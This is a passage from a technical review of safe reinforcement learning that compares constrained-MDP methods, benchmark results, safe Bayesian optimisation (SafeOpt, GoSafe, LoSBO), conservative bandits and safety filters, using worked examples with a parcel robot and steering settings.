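When the agent has to learn its environment, Müller and colleagues prove that the strong totals for both cost and lost reward over K episodes grow only like √K, up to logarithmic factors. At most about √K/ε episodes can then exceed the limit by ε or more. For ε = 1, leaving out constants, this is 1% of 10,000 episodes and 0.1% of a million. The agent must first follow a safe policy for a while to learn how the environment behaves. If that policy's margin below the limit halves, this phase can take up to four times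 as long. The result covers only problems small enough to list every state in a table.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches the same √K rate by switching the penalty weight between zero and a fixed high value. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, with exact values, the agent's latest policy converges to a solution. Designers need results like this because they want to deploy a single policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that guarantees for methods that update the policy and penalty weight together typically hold only for an impractical mixture of policies, and it proves stronger guarantees for the final policy.

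Current research still uses "violation" in both senses. Yu and colleagues present what they believe is the first computationally efficient method with √T bounds on regret and violation over T steps for a broad class of tasks that never reset. They measure violation as a signed sum, so a safe period can offset a dangerous one.

Even a strong violation total of zero limits only expected cost. The policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes has an expected cost of 1, so it never violates a limit of 1 on expected cost.

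### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Lagrangian methods react once they have measured a cost above the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to predict the next policy's cost before the agent uses it. Near the current policy π, the cost of a new policy π′ is approximately

$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr]$$

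where A_C(s, a) is how much more cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following π there. The states come from the current policy, so the agent can estimate this from data it already has. But the approximation gets worse as π′ moves away from π, because the new policy then visits other states.

CPO therefore looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted cost within d and stays close to the current policy. Closeness is measured by average KL divergence, which reflects how much the action probabilities change and must stay within a small number δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region. If none of them meets the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. CPO also recomputes the penalty weight on cost at each update, so the weight can't lag behind as it does in a Lagrangian method.

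The guarantee allows for errors in the prediction. The cost of the next policy is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. A much smaller δ would tighten it, but learning would slow down.

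In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO did far better than this worst case. They trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit and mostly kept it there. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty on it. Most of these experiments included a safety margin in the constraint, an extra cost for the predicted risk of entering an unsafe area soon.

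Later tests were less favourable to CPO. *GUARD* (2023), which compares methods on many simulated robots, found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall. Methods based on CPO kept more of the reward but did more harm, especially with complex robots. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) notes that trust-region methods can also oscillate around the limit, and proposes trust regions that contain only safe policies.

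### Guarantees for small problems

When there are few states, an agent can stay within the limit with high probability by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It calculates the highest cost each policy could have, given the data, and rules out every policy for which this exceeds the limit. From the rest, it picks the policy that could have the highest reward.

After its 25 runs through the yard, the parcel robot can't rule out a tip-over rate as high as 39%. Suppose its limit is an average of one tip-over per ten runs, and it knows that it never tips over in the corridor. It can then take the yard with a probability of 0.10/0.39, or about one morning in four, and each of those runs adds data. If the true rate is 5%, the highest rate it can't rule out falls to about 10% after roughly 740 yard runs, and the robot can then take the yard every morning. With a limit of zero,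 it would always take the corridor.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) turns this idea into an algorithm, OptPess-LP. With high probability, none of its policies exceeds the limit on expected cost, and its regret over K episodes is of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. It needs a lot of computation because it solves a linear program with roughly one variable for each combination of state, action and time step, or about a million variables for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. Another version in the same paper needs less computation but exceeds the limit in the early episodes.

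*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that the pessimistic test may reject every policy early in learning. In bandits, the usual solution is to assume one known safe action that always passes the test. This is harder to apply to long episodes with many states, because the limit then applies to whole policies instead of single actions.

### Safety Gym and its successors

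Large neural networks have no such guarantees, so the evidence comes from simulated tests. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move around hazards. Its best-known successor is Safety-Gymnasium (2023). In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, the cost signal records events such as touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and going too fast. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the original aim was to test whether an agent can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training. But the limits apply to expected total cost, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so an agent can meet them and still have some episodes with very high costs.

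*Saute RL* (2022) is unusual in reporting the tail as well as the average. Its results for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards, measured during training, were:

| Method | Average cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
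| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with no safety method, the PID method lowered the average cost by almost a third but raised the 99th-percentile cost. With CVaR, the average cost was only 1.0, but one episode in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. Sauté, the paper's own method, shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left and penalises it heavily once the budget runs out. It did best by far here, with almost the same reward as the others.

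Independent tests don't confirm this success. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safety methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Each result combines ten training runs of 500 million steps. In the table, "Push" is a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards to a moving goal, and "Velocity" is one where a humanoid robot has to move forward below a speed limit. P3O raises a penalty whenever the cost is too high, FOCOPS is a trust-region method, and CRPO improves the reward while the cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces the cost.

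| Method | Final policy within limit (24 settings) | Push, hardest level: reward / cost | Velocity, easiest level: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 12% | 49.5 / 461 | 5,376 / 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 5.8 / 24.9 | 2,443 / 12 |
| PPO with PID | 79% | 5.9 / 24.5 | 2,416 / 14 |
| P3O | 71% | 13.9 / 25.6 | 1,626 / 19 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 40.8 / 24.3 | 228 / 3 |
| CRPO | 58% | 10.1 / 25.2 | 2,824 / 29 |
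| PPO with Sauté | 25% | 25.0 / 294 | 2,867 / 481 |

No method was best on every task. FOCOPS did very well at pushing but hardly learned to move forward under the speed limit. Sauté mostly behaved like PPO without a limit, and its results depended on a single setting, the discount applied to the cost budget. With a discount of 0.95, its costs were 84 to 102 on the three tasks tested. With 0.999, it met the limit, but its reward was slightly negative on two of them.

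The percentages exaggerate some differences, because a cost of 25.3, only slightly over the limit, counts as a failure. All five of the PID method's failures exceeded the limit by 1.5 or less, so it was hardly less safe than PPO-Lagrangian. The PID method also did well in *HASARD* (2025), which tests agents that see through a camera in a 3D game. It consistently met the limits and outperformed the other methods most often, while PPO-Lagrangian often earned the least reward.

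Final costs also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues therefore measured the average excess over the limit across the whole run for four of the methods on the easiest levels. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the largest excess on every task except one. On the speed-limit task, its excess averaged more than 25 per episode, although its final policy was within the limit. The PID method exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it. On two navigation tasks, all four methods noticeably exceeded the limit because the agents first had to find out what was unsafe.

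Tuning can change the rankings. Limiting PPO to smaller updates raised the reward of three methods on the easiest pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, while their costs hardly changed. Designers also have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that PID and a standard augmented Lagrangian reduce fluctuations but often lower the final reward, while its own method avoids this. This result is promising but needs an independent test.

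### Agents that stand still

An agent that stands still usually causes no harm, so it meets the limit, but it earns almost no reward. It also stops collecting the data it would need to do better.

Suppose a robot learning to walk earns a reward of 1 and causes 10 units of harm per episode while it is clumsy. Once skilled, it would earn 10 and cause the same amount of harm, well within a limit of 25. With a penalty of λ per unit of harm, clumsy walking is worth 1 − 10λ, skilled walking 10 − 10λ, and standing still 0. If λ is between 0.1 and 1, skilled walking is better than standing still, but clumsy walking is worse. The robot has to walk clumsily before it can become skilled, so it settles on standing still, which is a local optimum.

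With a fixed penalty, the robot can keep standing still forever. Achiam and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with penalties of 1 and 5 per unit of cost. At 1 it incurred enormous costs, and at 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A Lagrangian method can escape standing still because it lowers the penalty, λ, while the cost is below the limit. With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 25, λ drops by 0.25 per episode of standing still, so it soon falls below 0.1. But by then the policy may hardly ever try to walk, so it learns very slowly. A purely pessimistic agent has no such escape, because standing still gives it no new data about walking.

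The initial penalty weight on harm involves the same trade-off. Starting it at zero lets the agent learn the task first but do harm in the meantime. When Achiam and colleagues started a Lagrangian method with a weight of 1,000 in their simplest environments, the agent stayed within the harm limit, but its reward could be much lower.

A low cost therefore means little unless the reward is reported with it. On the speed-limit task, FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that never exceeded the limit during training, but its reward was just 4% of PPO's. On the hardest level of another task, a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground. All five methods that met the limit there had a cost of about 1 and a reward of at most 0.1. They may have stopped exploring too early, or the task may be too hard, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. *A Unified Bellman Operator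 for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a stranger failure, in which one older method made a four-legged robot walk backwards in a test with a limit of zero.

The clearest case of too much caution in *CRAX* is a two-legged robot on a path with hazards. On the hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO had costs of only 6 to 15, against a limit of 25, and earned between 6% and 19% of PPO's reward. Subtracting the cost from the reward instead earned 39% of PPO's reward at a cost of 9.

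Tomilin and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, training on easier levels before harder ones, helped on this task and some others. The second was to train an agent without a limit and then switch to a safety method, so that the agent already had the skill when the limit took effect. On the path with hazards, these agents made better use of their cost budget. On a task with a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS was still over the limit at the end. Training without a limit first is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would do its damage during that phase.

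## How can an agent extend the region it knows to be safe?

An agent that must never do harm can still try new actions if it knows that similar actions are about equally safe. It starts from an action it knows to be safe, measures how much room for error that action leaves, and works out which nearby actions must also be safe. Then it tries one of those and repeats the process, which expands the safe set, meaning all the actions that the data so far show to be safe.

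### Stepping outward from a safe point

Suppose the parcel robot's steering has a single setting, x. The robot's safety margin is its smallest distance from the edge of the ramp during a run, in metres, and is negative if the robot goes over. An engineer knows that x = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most 1 metre per unit of x. If tests show that the margin at x = 0 is at least 0.5 metres, every setting from -0.5 to 0.5 is safe, because changing x by 0.5 can't reduce the margin by more than 0.5 metres.

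In general, a tested setting x certifies another setting x′ as safe if

$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the confidence interval at x and h is the lowest acceptable value, here 0. L is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the value can change from one setting to the next.

Suppose the true margin is 0.6 − 0.5x, so settings up to 1.2 are safe. Suppose also that the lower end of the interval is always 0.1 below the true margin. From x = 0 the robot certifies settings up to 0.5. A test at 0.5 extends the safe set to 0.75, a test there extends it to 0.875, and the steps keep halving. The robot never gets past 1, where the true margin is 0.1 and the lower end of the interval is 0. To go further, it would need more precise measurements.

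### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this rule. It treats each setting as a bandit arm and must only try arms whose average reward is at least h. A single function f therefore measures both reward and safety, though later versions model the two separately.

SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The values of f at any finite number of settings have a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel gives their covariances. A common kernel is k = exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between two settings and the length scale s determines how quickly the correlation fades. With this kernel and a prior average of 0, f has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere before the first test. After one test with result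 y and noise variance σ², the estimate and variance at distance d from the test are

$$\mu = \frac{k\,y}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

For y = 1 and σ² = 0.01 this gives:

| Distance from the test | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Half a length scale | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| One length scale | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Two length scales | 0.13 | 0.99 |

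The test gives a lot of information about nearby settings and almost none about distant ones. With more tests, the same calculation uses a matrix of covariances. The confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus β standard deviations.

In each round, SafeOpt considers the certified settings that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The setting could be the best one, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as every certified setting's lower end.
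- The setting could extend the safe set, because if its true value were at the upper end of its interval, that would certify at least one new setting.

It tests whichever of these has the widest interval. It uses pessimistic estimates to decide what it may test and optimistic estimates to judge what a test might reveal.

The tests that extend the safe set often bring little reward. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version of UCB that chooses only among settings certified as safe. On 100 random functions with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best value that could be reached safely. The UCB version sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't test low-reward settings at the edge of the safe set, and so never reached the better settings beyond it.

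If its assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually gets within ε of the best value it can safely reach. A setting is safely reachable if a method that knows f to within ε could certify it step by step from the starting point. Sui and colleagues don't promise the best safe setting overall, because no method with that precision could certify anything outside the reachable set. In the steering example, settings between 1 and 1.2 are safe but out of reach.

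SafeOpt was also tested on recorded film ratings and on data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where bad electrode configurations are often painful. In both tests, an optimistic method without a safety rule soon chose unsafe options. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set and very rarely recommended a film below the threshold.

### Reaching a state and getting back

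SafeOpt can jump to any setting in its safe set, but a rover has to drive from one place to the next. A patch of flat ground is useless to the rover if the only way there crosses a cliff. A crater floor may be safe to stand on and still trap the rover, as it did in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation. In a problem with many states, the agent therefore has to check that it can reach a state safely and return from it.

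Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, present a recent algorithm of this kind, CoLSafe-MDP. The agent knows where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each state is, and it gets noisy measurements of both. It keeps two sets of states:

- The pessimistic safe set contains states that the Lipschitz rule certifies from the lower ends of the intervals. The agent must also be able to enter each new state in one step from the previous safe set, and to return to that set through certified states.
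- The optimistic safe set applies the same checks to the upper ends of the intervals, so it contains the states that might still turn out to be safe. The agent gives up on everything outside it.

The agent only enters states in the pessimistic set. In its exploration phase, it looks for states in this set from which one action would lead to a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one. It takes the shortest path within the pessimistic set to the most uncertain of these states and takes measurements on the way. If no such state exists, it visits the most uncertain state in the pessimistic set. Once every interval in the pessimistic set is narrow enough, the agent plans for reward within that set, using optimistic reward estimates that it keeps updating.

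With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, either while exploring or afterwards, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost. The proof is by induction from the starting states. If all the intervals are correct and every state certified so far is safe, then the next state the Lipschitz rule certifies is also safe.

#### A cheaper estimate

A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes it take about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the measurements near each state. Each new measurement changes only a few stored sums, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

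Averaging measurements from nearby states introduces an error that more data can't remove. If the average includes measurements up to a distance λ away, the values at those states may differ from the value being estimated by as much as Lλ. With the settings of the first experiment (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise level 0.04, 400 states and δ = 0.05), the interval around the estimate is ±0.33 after one nearby measurement, ±0.14 after ten and ±0.10 after a hundred, and it never gets narrower than ±0.08.

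This limits the method's guarantee about reward. The final policy's value is at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy within the safe region, where β̄ is the target half-width of the intervals and must be greater than Lλ. With γ = 0.99, this allows a shortfall of more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the final policy could fall short by about a sixth of that and still satisfy the guarantee.

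#### The grid and Mars experiments

Murali and colleagues compared their method, CoLSafe-MDP, with SNO-MDP, an earlier two-phase approach that uses Gaussian processes. On a 20 × 20 grid with random rewards and safety values, neither method entered an unsafe state, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time.

The other experiment used terrain data from Mars on a 40 × 40 grid. A cell was unsafe if its slope was steeper than 29°, which ruled out a sixth of the grid.

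| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |
| Average reward in the final phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for safe exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The reported number of certified states can't be right, because a 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,333 are safe. The claim that the new method finds nearly three times as many safe states therefore needs checking. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops expansion early once the best policy heads for the interior of the safe set, so it was bound to certify fewer states. The difference in computing time is more convincing because it has a clear theoretical explanation.

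Known transitions are a strong assumption for a rover. If its wheels slip on sand, a move towards a certified cell may end in an uncertified one, and the proof no longer applies. The first experiment also does not test crater-like traps, because the agent can undo any move on that grid with the opposite move.

### A gap in the safe region

Suppose the steering settings from 0 to 1.2 are safe, those between 1.2 and 2 send the robot over the edge, and those from 2 to 3 are safe and make it much faster. If SafeOpt starts at 0, it never gets to 2. Each test certifies an unbroken range of settings around the one tested, so a range that crossed the gap would include unsafe settings, which the rule never certifies as long as L is correct. The safety rule therefore keeps the robot at a local optimum, the best of the low settings, no matter how many tests it runs or how precise they are.

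#### Testing with a way out

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to cross such gaps. SafeOpt runs each experiment to the end with the setting it chose, but a robot can change its policy partway through a run. GoSafe can therefore test a policy that it can't certify as safe, as long as it monitors the robot's state and switches to a safe backup policy in time. If the robot finishes the run without needing the backup, the new policy is safe, and the safe set can grow from there.

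GoSafe repeats three steps:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until it has explored the connected safe region.
2. It tests certified combinations of policies and other starting states, to learn which policy can serve as a backup in which states.
3. It tests uncertified policies with the backups ready. If it finds a new safe region, it goes back to step 1 and explores it.

Without the second step, GoSafe would have so few backup states that it would have to interrupt most later tests. It keeps a list of the interrupted policies and can try them again once it has more backup states.

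Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The pole never fell during the experiment. After 20 tests with SafeOpt and 100 in the second step, GoSafe began to try uncertified policies. Most triggered the backup, but one led to another safe region, where GoSafe found a slightly better policy.

An optimiser that discourages failures but allows them found a similarly good policy after 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Avoiding all failures took more than 120 tests, though the comparison isn't exact because the first optimiser's settings favoured faster exploration. The extra tests are worthwhile if a fall breaks the machine, but if a fall only wastes a minute, a method that accepts a few falls is better.

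#### Backups from ordinary runs

The second step becomes impractical when the state consists of many numbers, because GoSafe has to divide the possible states into a grid. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed this step. If a policy completes a safe run, it is a safe backup for every state the robot passed through, since what happens next depends only on the current state. GoSafeOpt stores all these states with the policy, so a single run can provide hundreds of backups without extra tests.

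During a risky test, GoSafeOpt continues only while some stored policy a, recorded at a state x_s, satisfies

$$\ell(a) \ge L_x\bigl(\lVert x - x_s\rVert + \Xi\bigr)$$

Here x is the current state, ℓ(a) is the certified safety margin of the policy, L_x is a limit on how fast the margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move before the next measurement. Suppose the margin is 0.5, L_x is 1 and Ξ is 0.1. The test can continue while the robot is within 0.4 of the stored state. If the next measurement shows that the robot has gone further, it is still within 0.5, so the backup can take over safely.

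This reasoning adds several assumptions to those of SafeOpt. The same policy must always produce the same run from the same state. The robot must measure its state often enough, and the designer must know how far it can move between measurements. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance from a wall. If safety instead meant keeping total cost within a limit of 25, a robot could incur 20 before the switch and 10 after it, breaking the limit even though neither part did so alone.

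GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also can't reach every safe region. They find the best safe policy only if they can run it, or another policy in the same safe region, without triggering a backup. If every policy in that region leads the agent through states that no backup covers, the algorithms interrupt each attempt and stay at the local optimum.

#### Tests on a robot arm

In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a target position, the good policies lay in a safe region separate from the one where the search began. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting policy in 200 tests, because that policy was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best result from an exhaustive search. On average over 20 runs, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's tests were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. The failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt-style expansion, so Sukhija and colleagues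 think SafeOpt might have failed in similar ways if it had started in the other region.

In another simulation, the arm had to follow a path. GoSafeOpt again did better than a version of SafeOpt, and neither had a failure in 20 runs. An optimiser that allows failures did about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 unsafe tests on average.

On a real robot arm working close to a wall, GoSafeOpt tuned three stiffness settings in 50 tests. The controller it found was stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately, and there were no failures in three runs. It also performed better than the SafeOpt version. However, Sukhija and colleagues couldn't show that the real task had a gap in its safe region, so the experiment is stronger evidence that GoSafeOpt can search globally than that it can cross gaps.

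### When the constants are wrong

All these methods rely on constants that the designer has to supply. In the first steering example, the margin drops by 0.5 per unit. If the designer assumed a maximum drop of 0.3 per unit, the agent would conclude from the test at x = 0 that settings up to 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 are safe, although any setting above 1.2 sends the robot over the edge. Underestimating the noise can have the same effect, because a single measurement that overstates the margin can then lead the agent to classify unsafe settings as safe.

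Choosing a large constant for safety reduces exploration. Suppose the robot can choose only settings spaced 0.1 apart. With L = 1 and the same measurement error as before, it can certify settings up to 0.9. With L = 2, it gets stuck at 0.7, because the lower end of the interval there is 0.15 and certifying the next setting requires 0.2. A constant that is too high can therefore create a local optimum even where the safe region has no gap.

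#### SafeOpt without its guarantee

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines a further weakness of SafeOpt's intervals in detail. For the intervals to be valid, the designer needs an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm grows as f gets larger or more jagged. The original formula for the intervals is also extremely cautious. Even if γ, a measure of how much the tests can reveal about f, is only 1, the intervals after ten rounds with δ = 0.05 extend more than 200 standard deviations on each side.

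As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2 or β = 3. They list the pendulum experiments with GoSafe among their examples. This invalidates the proof of safety. To find out whether it matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function:

| How they set β | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
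| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula with the norm bound set too low | 1,338 |
| Newer formula with the true norm | 0 |

With a failure probability of 1%, the formula should allow at most about 100 unsafe runs. In the newer formula, β is the norm plus a term for noise, so if the true norm is 10, β = 2 is much too small even without noise. These results come from one function, and β = 2 does better on some others. In a related experiment with 100 functions, the intervals for β = 2 failed to contain the true function in 27% of data sets on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions.

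The main remaining problem with the newer formula is the norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a numerical upper bound on it from the kind of knowledge engineers have, and a high guess may make the intervals so wide that exploration stops. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as they depend on this bound.

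#### Separating safety from the estimate

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called LoSBO that doesn't need the norm. After a test at x with result y, it certifies every setting x′ for which

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$$

where E is the largest possible measurement error. In the steering example, a reading of 0.6 with E = 0.1 and L = 1 certifies everything within 0.5, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad model slows learning but can't cause an accident. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not just highly probable.

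On several classes of test functions, LoSBO did better than the version of SafeOpt that uses the newer formula. However, it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

The designer still has to know L and E. These constants are easier to judge than the norm, because an engineer may well know how large a sensor's error can be or how sensitive a machine is to a setting. But learning L from tests is risky, because the tests have to be safe before L is known. A robot that has tested only settings between 0 and 0.5 has measured how fast the margin changes there, but the margin may change much faster above 0.5.

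*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes estimating L as about as difficult as estimating the norm, and estimates the norm from data instead. The estimate is designed to be too high rather than too low, and the paper proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such a proof still needs assumptions about which functions the agent may encounter, because no finite number of safe tests can rule out a sudden drop just beyond the tested points.

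Designers can also get the constants from a simulator. Sukhija and colleagues used one to find suitable ranges for the robot arm, then made the final adjustments in controlled tests on the real machine. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind their guarantee are hard to verify in practice.

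## How does a fallback policy limit the damage from exploring?

Many organisations already have a policy that works reasonably well, such as a website's current design or a robot controller trained in a simulator. A learning agent can use it as a fallback policy, experimenting while the risk is acceptable and otherwise doing what the fallback would do. GoSafe used such backups to cross gaps between separate parts of a safe region, and the same idea can also limit lost income or total harm.

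### Paying for experiments in advance

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. A standard bandit algorithm could break this limit early on, because it begins by trying everything. They therefore require that after every round t

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

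where μ₀ is the average reward of the current design (the baseline) and α is the share of it that the agent may give up.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, so the agent has to average at least 0.45. Each baseline round earns 0.05 more than that. An untried arm might earn nothing, which would leave the agent 0.45 short, so it must first play nine baseline rounds to cover each trial. Ninety baseline rounds therefore allow ten trials. Over those 100 rounds, the agent earns at least 90 × 0.5 = 45, which is the required total.

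The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the arm that UCB would pull. It then adds up the lower ends of the confidence intervals for all its past pulls and the proposed one. If the total meets the requirement, it pulls the arm; otherwise it plays the baseline. It always uses the latest intervals, so old trials count for more as the agent learns. Once the data show that a new arm is worth at least 0.45, ten trials that counted as 0 count as at least 4.5 in total, and each further trial of that arm adds enough to cover its own share of the requirement.

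A simpler method would play the baseline until the savings cover the largest loss that ordinary UCB could cause, and then run UCB. This would multiply the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order K/(αμ₀) for K new arms, up to logarithmic factors, and this term matters less as the experiment gets longer. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an added loss of this order in the worst case, even if the company only has to meet its target at the end. If the rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds, the added term in their bound grows with the square of 1/(αμ₀), so the factor is 400 instead of 20.

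The limit applies to average rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the agent actually receives, but assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to problems with many states, but describes a guarantee on actual rewards as impossible there. Two runs of the same random policy can end differently, so even an agent that copies the baseline exactly can fall behind it by chance.

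Saving up reward in baseline rounds this way works because no trial can lose more than 0.45. If a single bad trial can destroy a robot, no number of baseline rounds makes up for that loss, and something has to check each action before the robot takes it.

### Shields and safety filters

A shield, or safety filter, is a separate program between the policy and the machine. The policy proposes an action and the filter predicts where it would lead. If the action looks too dangerous, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action or with the fallback policy's action.

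Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its fallback is to brake, which slows it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If the filter checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the filter lets it drive on only if the wall is at least 1.2 metres away. Checking only that the next position is safe isn't enough, because a robot moving at that speed half a metre from the wall hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

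This filter requires data on the robot's speed, its distance from the wall and how well its brakes work, but not on its task. When there are only a few states, a designer can list the forbidden actions for each one. More complex machines need a model of how they move, with a limit on the model's error, and often a program that plans several steps ahead before every action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) points out two drawbacks of such filters. With some of them, the policy never learns to be safe without the filter, which is a problem if the filter needs computing power that is available only during training. It is also often unclear how far the resulting policy falls short of the best safe one.

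Their own method, SAILR, replaces the model of the machine with an estimate of risk. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of ending in an unsafe state if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback. SAILR compares this with the risk if the fallback acts straight away:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{fallback})$$

The fallback policy takes over if an action's risk exceeds the fallback's risk by more than a threshold. For example, if the fallback's risk is 1% and the threshold is 2 percentage points, the robot may take an action with a 2% risk but not one with a 6% risk.

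The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1. An ordinary method such as PPO can therefore learn to avoid takeovers, and the trained policy can run without the filter. The policy's risk is at most the fallback's risk plus an error that depends on how well the algorithm has learned. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard CMDP methods.

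### SOOPER: switching before the budget runs out

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER, which limits the total cost of an episode. It starts with a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and learns a model of how the real system behaves. At each step t, the agent may take its proposed action only if

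$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The sum is the cost so far, d is the budget, and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the fallback. If the condition fails, the fallback chooses the action instead.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. If the estimated remaining cost is 3.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent may keep exploring. If it is 4.2, the total is 10.2 and the fallback policy takes over.

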